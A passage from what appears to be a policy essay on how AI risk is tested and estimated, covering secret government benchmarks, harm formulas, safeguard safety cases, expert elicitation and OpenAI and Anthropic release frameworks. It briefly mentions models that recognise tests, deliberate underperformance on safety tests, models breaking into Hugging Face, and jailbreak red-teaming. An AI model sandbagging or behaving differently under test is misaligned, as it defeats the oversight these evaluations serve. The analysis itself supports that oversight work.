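The administration has meanwhile asked companies to check themselves. In late September, Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Internal audits can find problems that outsiders would miss, but they don't make companies' results comparable.

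### Which parts need to be secret?

The reasons for secrecy are strongest for the test items. Leaked hacking tasks that used unpatched flaws could help attackers directly. Biology tests carry a similar risk. For instance, the marking guides for FAR.AI's leaderboard list the harmful information a successful answer would contain.

There is also a case for hiding the exact threshold, because a developer who knew it could hold back a little effort during testing so that a model scored just below it. But hiding it would also keep developers from preparing safeguards before a model reaches it. The government could address both concerns by describing publicly the abilities that matter, such as breaking into a defended company network without help, and keeping the numerical cut-off private.

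Overall results are less sensitive. OpenAI and Irregular already publish detailed hacking scores, so a foreign intelligence service would learn little from hearing that GPT-6 Astra was a covered model. The list of agencies involved, the procedure for disputing decisions and the scheme's legal basis contain no test items.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders could spot the possibly unreachable threshold in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 only because Anthropic had published it. The NSA's threshold could contain a similar error, and only a few people would be able to notice. Many of the developers' staff lack security clearances, so even the engineers who know a model best may not be able to check how officials tested it.

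The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres have secure buildings and experience with AI and cybersecurity, and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

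This would be a clear improvement, because people with the right expertise would check the NSA's work. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. The centres would therefore be independent of the companies but much less independent of the government. Their findings would presumably stay classified, so the public would have to trust the centres as well as the NSA.

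The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. This reform is easier to defend because the criteria would describe hospitals, banks and power companies without revealing anything about the test.

NIST combines secret test items with public results in its long-running tests of face recognition. Companies submit their software, NIST runs it on photographs that it doesn't release, and anyone can look up each company's error rates. Developers therefore can't train on the photographs or hide a bad result. This method would be harder to use with leading AI models, because their developers are unlikely to hand over the weights, so NIST would have to send its secret items to the companies' servers. Earlier agreements gave NIST access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements didn't require public transparency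 and left out other leading developers.

### Dividing up the work

None of these organisations is well placed to do every job. Government is best placed to hold test items that would be dangerous if leaked, because it can protect them and doesn't sell AI models. Non-profits and testing companies are better suited to testing safeguards, because they can use attacks that are already public and have good reason to publish embarrassing results, provided the developers they test aren't their main source of income. Industry bodies can supply common definitions and scoring formats.

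Whoever writes a test should not also decide how to respond to a bad result. An agency that has to defend its own benchmark may be slow to admit that the benchmark is wrong, and a company that writes its own test can adjust it when a launch is at stake. Keeping at least two tests in each area is worth the cost. If FAR.AI and Gray Swan use different methods and both find a model's safeguards weak, its developer can't easily blame the test. A developer that has trained for one test will also stand out when its results on the other don't improve.

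For the American scheme, the easiest first step would be to release the seven-page framework with the sensitive numbers blacked out. The government says it can't separate out even one passage for release. That is hard to believe, because private companies are supposed to follow these rules.

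## How is a test score turned into an estimate of risk?

A shared test lets people compare models, but nobody can tell from the score alone how much harm a model would cause. Estimating that takes several more numbers that most benchmark builders don't collect, such as how many people will try to misuse the model and how much damage each successful attempt would do.

Safety benchmarks also test mostly for risks that are already known. Yu and colleagues sorted the 210 safety benchmarks in their review by how familiar the tested risks were. Of these, 170 (81%) test only for known problems, usually with fixed prompts such as a list of old jailbreaks. Another 33 test for new versions of known problems, for instance by using a program to rewrite prompts until one works. Five cover problems that machine-learning researchers understand but safety testers tend to overlook, and only two test for failures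 that nobody had predicted. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks come with a clear statement of which risks they leave out.

Most of the benchmarks rely on pass-or-fail rates and few grade severity, so they usually provide only one of the inputs a risk estimate needs, the failure rate. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and regard their counts as indicative rather than exact.

### Adjusting for how often people ask

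Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction, which multiplies the failure rate by how common such requests are in real use:

harmful answers per request = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

The earlier comparison of hateful and violent requests sent to Claude 3 Haiku used this formula. Two of the four results printed in the paper's full table don't follow from the formula.

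| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Result by the formula | Printed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 0.0015 | 0.0115 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 0.0090 | 0.0012 |

The paper's appendix probably explains the error. It lists the two refusal rates the other way round, with 84.8% for violence and 80.6% for sexual content. Those rates give 0.0012 for violence and 0.0115 for sexual content, which match the main table's results with the rows swapped. The main table therefore seems to have both the refusal rates and the results in the wrong rows. With either set of rates, sexual content is the most common kind of harmful answer. It is about six times as common as violence using the main table's rates, and about ten times using the appendix's.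 The printed results put violence first. The appendix's rates would also reduce the gap between violent and hateful answers from 22-fold to about 17-fold.

The correction improves on raw refusal rates but leaves out severity. Sexual content ranks highest, though much of it is presumably fiction that hurts nobody. If one request in ten million concerned a biological weapon and the model answered half of such requests, the result would be 0.00000005, far below every value in the table.

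The overall frequency of harmful answers also counts a determined attacker's requests the same as anyone else's. Suppose a model refuses 99% of requests on some subject. Someone who rewords his request 200 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one answer, if the attempts are independent. On a service that handles 10 million requests, his attempts would add only about two harmful answers, which would hardly change the overall frequency even though he may need only one.

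Weighting by use can also make an unpopular model look safe. In another example, Yu and colleagues tested how models respond to American teenagers in a mental-health crisis. In scenarios about suicide attempts resulting in injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The estimated potential harm was still about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. Weighting by use makes sense for accidental harm, but popularity matters much less for misuse because an attacker can choose whichever model will help him.

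### From harmful answers to harm

Yu and colleagues also show how to get from a failure rate to money. They estimate what copyright violations could cost a platform with about 1,000 daily users by multiplying five numbers:

- how often GPT-4 Turbo gives in to a jailbreak asking for copyrighted material (0.6%)
- the share of real requests that use a jailbreak (about 1%)
- the share of violations that lead to a lawsuit (about 0.2%)
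- the number of requests a year (about 3.65 million)
- a typical award of damages ($31,591)

The answer is roughly $10,000 a year, which they offer as an illustration.

This estimate of the expected loss is probably much too low, because $31,591 is the average award on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to a few very large awards. An expected loss should use the ordinary average. If awards follow a lognormal distribution with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the ordinary average is around $400,000, and the expected loss rises to about $180,000 a year. When harms vary this much, rare, very large cases make up most of the expected loss, so a calculation based on a typical case misses most of it.

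For misuse, analysts also need to subtract the harm that attackers would do without AI. A basic model looks like this:

added harm per year = attempts per year × (success rate with AI − success rate without AI) × harm per success × (1 − share of attempts in which safeguards deter the use of AI)

Suppose a type of fraud is attempted 10,000 times a year and each success causes an average loss of $50,000. AI raises the success rate from 2% to 3%, but safeguards lead 60% of the fraudsters to continue without it. The added harm is 10,000 × 0.01 × $50,000 × 0.4, or $2 million a year.

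The next example is a rare attack that could kill many people. With the made-up middle values below, AI would add 50 expected deaths a year. The last column shows how that total changes when one input moves from its low to its high value and the others stay at their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Added deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 12.5 to 200 |
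| Rise in success rate (percentage points) | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 to 250 |
| Deaths per success | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 million | 0.5 to 5,000 |
| Share of attempts deterred from using AI | 90% | 75% | 50% | 20 to 100 |

The number of deaths per successful attempt has the largest effect on the result, and no test of an AI model measures it. A capability test helps estimate only the rise in the success rate, and a safeguard test only the share deterred. The estimate ranges from one added death a century, if all four inputs take their most favourable values, to 200,000 a year if they take their least favourable. For common crimes such as fraud, the main unknown is how many more AI makes possible, because police and insurers know roughly what a typical fraud costs.

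The model works better for comparing safeguards than for estimating the absolute level of risk. If new filters raised the share deterred from 50% to 90%, the added harm would fall by four-fifths whatever the other three inputs were. A developer can therefore rank two sets of safeguards without knowing how deadly an attack would be, but can't tell whether either set is good enough.

This basic version also holds the number of attempts fixed, although cheap and easy tools tend to attract new attackers. If AI doubled the number of attempted frauds from 10,000 to 20,000 and left the success rate at 2%, there would be 200 more victims, but the formula would put the added harm at zero. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* avoids this by calculating total harm with AI and subtracting total harm without it, so attempts, success rates and harm per success can all change.

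### A safety case for safeguards

The number of attackers that safeguards will deter is hard to guess because it depends on how much trouble each attacker is willing to take. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could measure that trouble and turn it into a risk estimate. The developer's model is capable enough to help with some large-scale harm, so the developer has to show that safeguards keep the expected added harm below a chosen threshold.

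The developer first asks specialists to write a set of requests that covers the route to that harm. Red-teamers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many answers each person gets over time. An answer gets full credit if it is as helpful as the same model's answer without safeguards. Account bans would keep interrupting the work, so the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty instead. A second team sets the penalty by trying to open new accounts despite identity checks. FAR.AI measures similar effort in dollars for its leaderboard, but doesn't estimate how many attackers would pay.

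The developer then puts these times into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. This model requires the number of attempts a year, the damage from each success, how long attackers will persist, and how their chance of success grows with time. Safeguards slow that growth. For example, an attacker might need ten days to make 100 useful requests to an AI model without safeguards. If getting around safeguards takes another 20 days, the attacker's chance of success on day 30 is what it would otherwise have been on day 10.

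Suppose there are ten attempts a year, and half of the attackers give up after 30 days and the rest after 90. Attackers spend one day getting round the safeguards for every two days of useful work, so 90 days of effort gives them only 60 days of help.

| | Chance of success after 30 days | Chance of success after 90 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 0% | 1% | 0.05 |
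| AI without safeguards | 1% | 5% | 0.30 |
| AI with safeguards | 0.5% | 3% | 0.175 |

The unguarded model adds 0.25 successes a year and the guarded one adds 0.125, so in this invented case the safeguards halve the added risk. Multiplying by the damage per success gives the figure that the developer compares with its threshold. (The paper's formula for risk without an AI assistant contains the success curve for an unguarded assistant. This must be a misprint, since a guarded model could then never appear to add any risk.)

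Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their risk model's assumptions are false, but think developers can compensate by choosing cautious values. For example, the number of attempts in the model is fixed, and AI affects risk only by saving attackers time. The model also includes only novice attackers with less than $30,000, so the developer must argue separately that its AI doesn't add much risk by helping anyone else. That may be difficult in biology, where people with some training may gain more from AI than beginners do.

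The estimate can also suddenly go out of date if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, because other attackers then need hardly any time to get past the safeguards. The developer therefore keeps its red team working after release and has it search social media and black markets for jailbreaks. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to fix the safeguards or restrict access.

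Clymer and colleagues tested this deadline in a simulation with example inputs. After a universal jailbreak appeared, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because attackers still needed a long time to finish their projects. A one-month response would have been fast enough in that simulation, but it would be far too slow for an attack that takes a few days. Clymer and colleagues do not solve that problem.

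Finally, the developer sets out its argument as a tree of claims. The top claim is that the model doesn't raise risk above the threshold. The claims supporting it include that the requests represent what attackers would ask, that the red-teamers are more capable than typical novice attackers, and that the developer will respond within a month. An outsider could check the evidence for some of these claims. For example, the red-teamers earn large sums for breaking the safeguards and own no shares in the company. But the uplift model's inputs rest on expert judgement. Another claim, that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, has become harder to defend since 2025 because newer models are better at recognising tests.

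Murray and colleagues point out that high confidence in the top claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim below it. If an argument needed ten independent claims and each had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be only about 60%. If any claim were false, the developer would no longer have shown that the model was safe, though the model wouldn't necessarily be dangerous.

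### Asking experts to fill the gaps

When researchers can't get an input from a trial or crime records, they usually ask experts to estimate it. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this for the step of a cyberattack in which a criminal group creates malware and installs it on a large company's systems. They assumed the group had a 25% chance of success without AI. They showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from the hacking benchmark Cybench, which the fastest human teams had solved in times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if it used a model that could solve that task but nothing harder.

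The experts put the chance at 30 to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40 to 65% with a model that had saturated Cybench. They disagreed widely, only seven of them answered every question, and the team discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood the questions. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, models now solve about 93% of Cybench, so a newer model could be much more dangerous without changing the estimate.

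*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* extends the method to nine kinds of attack. The team broke each attack into steps and drew random values from the estimates for every step, which gives a range of possible losses instead of a single figure. Nine human experts estimated one attack, ransomware against small companies, and each had to make 50 estimates. That was a lot of work for one attack, so for the others the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts with different backgrounds. Both groups estimated the ransomware attack, and the humans expected a much larger increase in losses than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

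In seven of the nine cases, the models of late 2025 raised the estimated losses. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce them. Claude had reasoned that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but the reduction was partly an artefact. Claude's ranges were narrower than those in the baseline estimates, so they left out the rare, expensive cases that raise the average. Phishing showed the largest increase. Recorded phishing was roughly flat through 2025, which does not support this estimate, though such counts would not show an increase in losses per attack. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

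Other researchers start from an ability that AI might give attackers and estimate the consequences. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), combines historical cases with expert judgement. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveys 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* covers data-destroying programs that spread by themselves, as WannaCry and NotPetya did.

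| Harm | Assumed ability | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic started by a lone attacker (GovAI) | AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack | From 0.15% to 1.0% a year |
| Human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people (*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*) | Several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | From 0.3% to 1.5% a year (median specialist) |
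| Worm attack that causes at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 (GovAI) | AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to build the most powerful kind of exploit | About three times as likely |

GovAI estimates that the first change would cause 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, valued at about $100 billion. This implies that an average epidemic of this kind would kill about 1.4 million people, so the estimate depends heavily on how deadly the virus is. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar middle estimates, with wide ranges. GovAI's estimate also depends on models having an ability that mid-2025 models did not show in the laboratory trial with 153 novices, even on much easier tasks.

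*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives the largest estimate for hacking, $67.9 billion a year in added harm if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview through a public service. About 73% of this comes from phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware. The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion), and most of the other inputs are the researchers' own assumptions.

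The $67.9 billion also leaves out what defenders gain from AI. If defenders used AI to offset three-quarters of the added harm from common attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. California's law SB 53 counts $1 billion in damage from a single incident as catastrophic. Both totals are far higher, but the paper acknowledges that a year of small frauds can add up to far more than $1 billion without any catastrophe. The paper gives no figure for biology because there is too little evidence.

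### How good are the experts' guesses?

Researchers can seldom check this kind of estimate, but the laboratory trial let them do so. The people Parry and colleagues surveyed expected far more novices to succeed with AI than the 5.2% who did. The virologists knew the most about the work but were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40%, compared with 16% for the superforecasters. The groups were small, so this ranking could be partly luck, but it is a reason not to rely only on specialists.

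The same people estimated the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After they learned the trial's result, the median fell to 0.2%. When asked to suppose that a future trial found AI multiplied novices' success by five, they gave a median of only 0.7%. Such a result would therefore move the median much less than the forecasters' estimates already differed. The range of answers narrowed in the second survey, but the forecasters had seen each other's answers by then, so their closer agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

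### Are rough numbers better than none?

Critics can fairly object that a figure such as 1.0% looks like a measurement but is mostly opinion. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that simplified scores may encourage "premature closure", even though one risk can involve many interacting scenarios. Engineers developed probabilistic methods largely for parts that break at measurable rates. Yu and colleagues cite Roel Dobbe's argument that these methods may not suit AI at all, because its failures arise from interactions between people, institutions and software.

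This problem is worse for rare catastrophes because there are too few of them to check the estimate against. American aviation rules require that catastrophic failures happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can support such a figure by testing components and studying many flights. Nobody can do this for an epidemic started by a lone attacker. If the chance were constant, it would take about 300 years without such an epidemic to rule out a yearly risk of 1% with 95% confidence.

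An analyst can also change the risk estimate without changing any facts, for example by measuring risk per interaction instead of per year. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the chance of harm in one interaction with an AI system may be tiny while the chance of some harm during the year is high. If one conversation in ten million led to serious harm, a service with a billion conversations a year would have about 100 cases. For a harm that has never happened, some analysts would estimate the probability as zero, while others would start from a prior belief and never reach zero. A company could choose the methods that give the lowest estimate, even if it disclosed all its working.

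Murray and colleagues reply that vague words are worse than numbers. A developer that calls a risk "low" is also making an estimate, but others can't tell what it is or check whether it was wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage from cyberattacks and losses barely change, people can see the mistake, whereas almost no outcome could disprove a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase attacks. Numbers also show where experts disagree, which helps researchers decide what to test next. Yu and colleagues add that nuclear power and aviation also involve complicated human systems. Engineers in those fields treat their estimates as approximate and add safety margins.

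This reply is strongest for hacking and fraud, where records of losses can eventually show that a forecast was wrong. For epidemics, researchers can check only some of the forecast's inputs, as they did in the laboratory trial.

A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suspects that experts would do better if researchers described everything a model can do and asked directly for the yearly risk, instead of building up an estimate from benchmark tasks. This would let experts use evidence that no benchmark captures. It would also avoid multiplying errors, since overestimating each of four inputs by 50% makes the result about five times too high. But when a direct estimate turns out wrong, nobody can tell which part of the reasoning failed. Developers could ask for both kinds of estimate and investigate any large gap between them.

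Rough estimates are useful, but how far they can be relied on depends on the decision. Suppose a filter costs $100 million a year, counting the inconvenience to legitimate users, and would prevent half of the $100 billion in added harm that GovAI estimates per year. The filter would still be worth its cost if that estimate were a hundred times too high. A year's delay that cost $20 billion and prevented all of that year's added harm would be worthwhile if GovAI were right, but not if its estimate were ten times too high. GovAI's estimate is therefore good support for the filter, but it isn't precise enough to settle whether the delay is worthwhile.

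## How do developers turn results into decisions?

Before releasing a model, developers mostly compare its test results with the capability thresholds in their frontier AI framework, and they rarely estimate how much harm it would cause each year. A few senior people then decide what to do. They have a lot of discretion, because neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's sets a test score that would automatically block a release.

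### From a list of risks to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example of how developers turn results into decisions. The company used it in September 2026 to decide on the release of GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI first chooses which risks to track. An ability qualifies only if it could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even a large wave of cloned shops like the Joann copies would fall far below that threshold. The harm must also be plausible, measurable, impossible to achieve with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three areas that currently qualify are biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research.

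Requiring a risk to be measurable may reduce attention to the risks that are hardest to test. For example, OpenAI studies whether models deliberately underperform on safety tests, but has no threshold for this behavior.

Each area OpenAI tracks has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or if it can make one by itself using laboratory equipment. For biology and hacking, OpenAI promises safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it promises safeguards during development as well, and says it will halt further development until it has specified them.

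OpenAI compares the help a model gives with known weapons to the help available from 2021 tools. This baseline doesn't rise when other companies release dangerous models, but it can't show how much harm OpenAI would prevent by withholding a model today.

OpenAI starts with automated evaluations. For each one, it sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, gives it the best tools available, and treats the result as a lower limit on what attackers could achieve. If the results are unclear, it can order slower work such as a laboratory study or expert red-teaming.

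A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, then judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. It bases its judgement on all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are, and not on the scores alone.

If the model has crossed the threshold, staff list the ways it could cause severe harm and match each to a safeguard. They can argue that users won't be able to get the dangerous help, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. The group can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, makes the final decision.

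OpenAI repeats the process for each new frontier model and for major changes to old ones, such as letting users train a model further or releasing its weights. Smaller updates lead it to do so only if they make the model unexpectedly more capable. OpenAI's examples of changes that call for a repeat don't include outsiders finding better ways to elicit an old model's abilities. The company says it watches for new elicitation methods and reassesses its tests "as needed", which leaves the timing up to the company.

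### When is a model too good at hacking?

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares Forum members' thresholds for hacking. The table paraphrases those it lists as in force in January 2026.

| Company | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Helping a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them |
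| Anthropic | Significantly improving or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta | Breaking into a well-protected company network automatically, exploiting critical new flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them, or causing widespread economic damage through fraud |
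| Microsoft (High level) | Giving someone of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks |
| OpenAI (High level) | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |

Most of these thresholds concern either help for people with little skill or attacks that need no human. But the Forum acknowledges that companies haven't agreed on the meaning of words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material". They also haven't agreed on what makes a target well defended. Two companies could therefore get identical results and disagree in good faith about whether a model had crossed a threshold.

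Google DeepMind's threshold is especially hard to test because it depends on expected harm, which a hacking score doesn't measure. Meta's is the only threshold in the table that mentions fraud, although victims of online crime lose much more money to fraud than to the break-ins that hacking tests imitate. The Forum also notes that most frameworks focus on low-skilled attackers and barely cover expert groups. That looks like a serious gap now that state-backed groups have used AI agents in real attacks.

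The Forum's members agree that no single test can show whether a model has crossed a threshold. They recommend combining several tests but don't know which combination is enough. Developers often test a model before and after adding safeguards, and again close to release in case later training has made it more capable.

Outsiders can't easily compare the results because the companies use different tests. The Forum's partial list of public benchmarks in its members' reports has nine entries, and seven of them were each used by only one company. Three companies used each of the other two, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix bugs in ordinary software, so it is only indirect evidence of how well the model could carry out a cyberattack.

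### Who decides, and when can they make an exception?

OpenAI and Anthropic both give the final decision to their chief executives, but their boards have different powers. The Anthropic column describes version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | The chief executive or someone the chief executive appoints | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy |
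| Oversight | The board can reverse the decision, and one of its committees can review it | The board and an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, receive the decision afterwards, but must approve it if a comparison with rivals played a major role |
| New assessment | Before releasing a frontier model or making a major change to one | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model |
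| Exception | It can reduce safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones | It can proceed when the industry's overall risk is high, partly on the grounds that its own models add relatively little |

A chief executive can act quickly but is also responsible for the company's revenue. At OpenAI, leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can make decisions without its advice. Members who expect to be overruled, or not reappointed, may find it hard to recommend an expensive delay.

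Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. These practices make it harder for leadership to hide a bad decision. But the employees can't block a release, and a decision can be unwise without breaking the policy.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite weakened that commitment and separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

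In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic wrote that he expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

Anthropic's argument makes sense when rivals are close behind, but every developer in a race can use it, including the least careful one. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. By "highly capable" it means able to automate AI research, so a model dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology wouldn't trigger this promise.

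OpenAI's exception has stricter conditions. The company must confirm what its rival has done, conclude that weaker safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition achieves little if the rival has hardly any safeguards. A company could weaken its safeguards a lot and still do better than Grok 4.5 did on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI would decide whether that condition is met.

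Companies also restrict models without using a threshold. Anthropic's current policy has four thresholds, covering known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, AI systems that might sabotage important work, and automated research. It has none for hacking, and its list of changes since February doesn't include removing one. Yet Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because of the model's hacking ability. This seems to have been a separate judgement, and probably a good one. But without a stated threshold, outsiders can't predict when Anthropic will restrict the next model or what would persuade it to lift the limits.

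### GPT-6 Astra

The release of Astra shows OpenAI's process under pressure. It was the first model that the company rated Critical for hacking.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of hacking ability, and paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
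| August 28 | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| September 1 | Concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| September 3 | Released Astra to the public, with its most advanced hacking abilities reserved for selected users |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a process that took 27 days from the first warning to the public release. The company based the warning on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. It acted before it was sure, which is the right approach when further tests take weeks and the model may already be dangerous to work on.

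OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the Astra test results and a separate security incident as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI had paused some training after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, an incident that didn't involve Astra. It is therefore hard to know whether a worrying score alone would have led to the delay.

*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes Astra's attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, which gave OpenAI good evidence for the Critical rating. One of the two definitions of Critical requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" such systems without human help. The published examples cover only two systems, so OpenAI seems to have had some doubt and chosen the more cautious rating.

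The evidence that the safeguards were good enough is harder to judge, because OpenAI hasn't published what refusal rate would be high enough for a Critical model. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries.

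Refusals are only one layer of protection. OpenAI also uses filters, treats risky accounts more strictly and has a team on call to respond to new jailbreaks, so the 8.5% is not an attacker's chance of beating the whole system. An estimate of that chance, or of the time and money an attacker would need, would be much more useful for a release decision.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development until it had specified safeguards for a Critical model. In August it wrote new security requirements and let work on Astra continue where that work met them. But OpenAI had also said in its April 2025 framework that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the rewrite was still in progress. OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new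 training practices when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on September 28.

The wording of OpenAI's rules allows two readings. OpenAI followed them if the August requirements count as the missing standard, but it resumed too early if the standard had to be in the published framework. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic had already complained in 2025 that the framework set no level of assurance for safeguards and so wasn't "much of a commitment".

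OpenAI's new rules for monitoring its own models are more specific. Automated monitors check for unauthorised behaviour, and the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Promises about releases would also be much easier to check if they specified a trigger, a deadline and a default action.

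### Limit the users, the answers or the knowledge?

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. It released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, but its apps sent requests about hacking and other sensitive subjects to a weaker model. OpenAI combined the two approaches for Astra by applying strict safeguards to public use and giving vetted defenders more access.

Limiting access to vetted users works best when harmful and legitimate requests look the same. This is often true of hacking, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda showed with neutrally worded questions. A filter can't reliably determine from the text of a request whether the user owns the target server, but the developer can check who the user is. However, vetting favours large organisations that the developer already knows. A volunteer who maintains a widely used code library may need the model as much as a bank does but not know how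 to apply for access.

Sending risky requests to a weaker model lets far more people use the new one. This works well if dangerous requests are easy to recognise and ordinary users rarely make similar ones. Fable 5's filters were so broad that professional biologists couldn't use the model for their research. A company can reduce this problem by exempting trusted users from the filters, which Anthropic's policy allows.

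OpenAI offers vetted defenders a programme called Daybreak Blue, but at first only a small group of testers could use Astra's advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI admitted that its limits would also block some legitimate efforts to fix vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Delaying defenders weakens security if attackers can use another model in the meantime. Developers should therefore measure how much legitimate work their safeguards block, as well as how many attacks.

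Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data or remove the knowledge from a model after training. OpenAI lists both as possible safeguards. They are particularly attractive for downloadable models, which filters and account bans can't protect. But defenders lose the knowledge too, and an attacker with the weights may be able to train some of it back in. A developer that does this needs to test the model before and after, on both legitimate and harmful tasks, to measure how much its performance on each has dropped.

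### Do the published results support the decisions?

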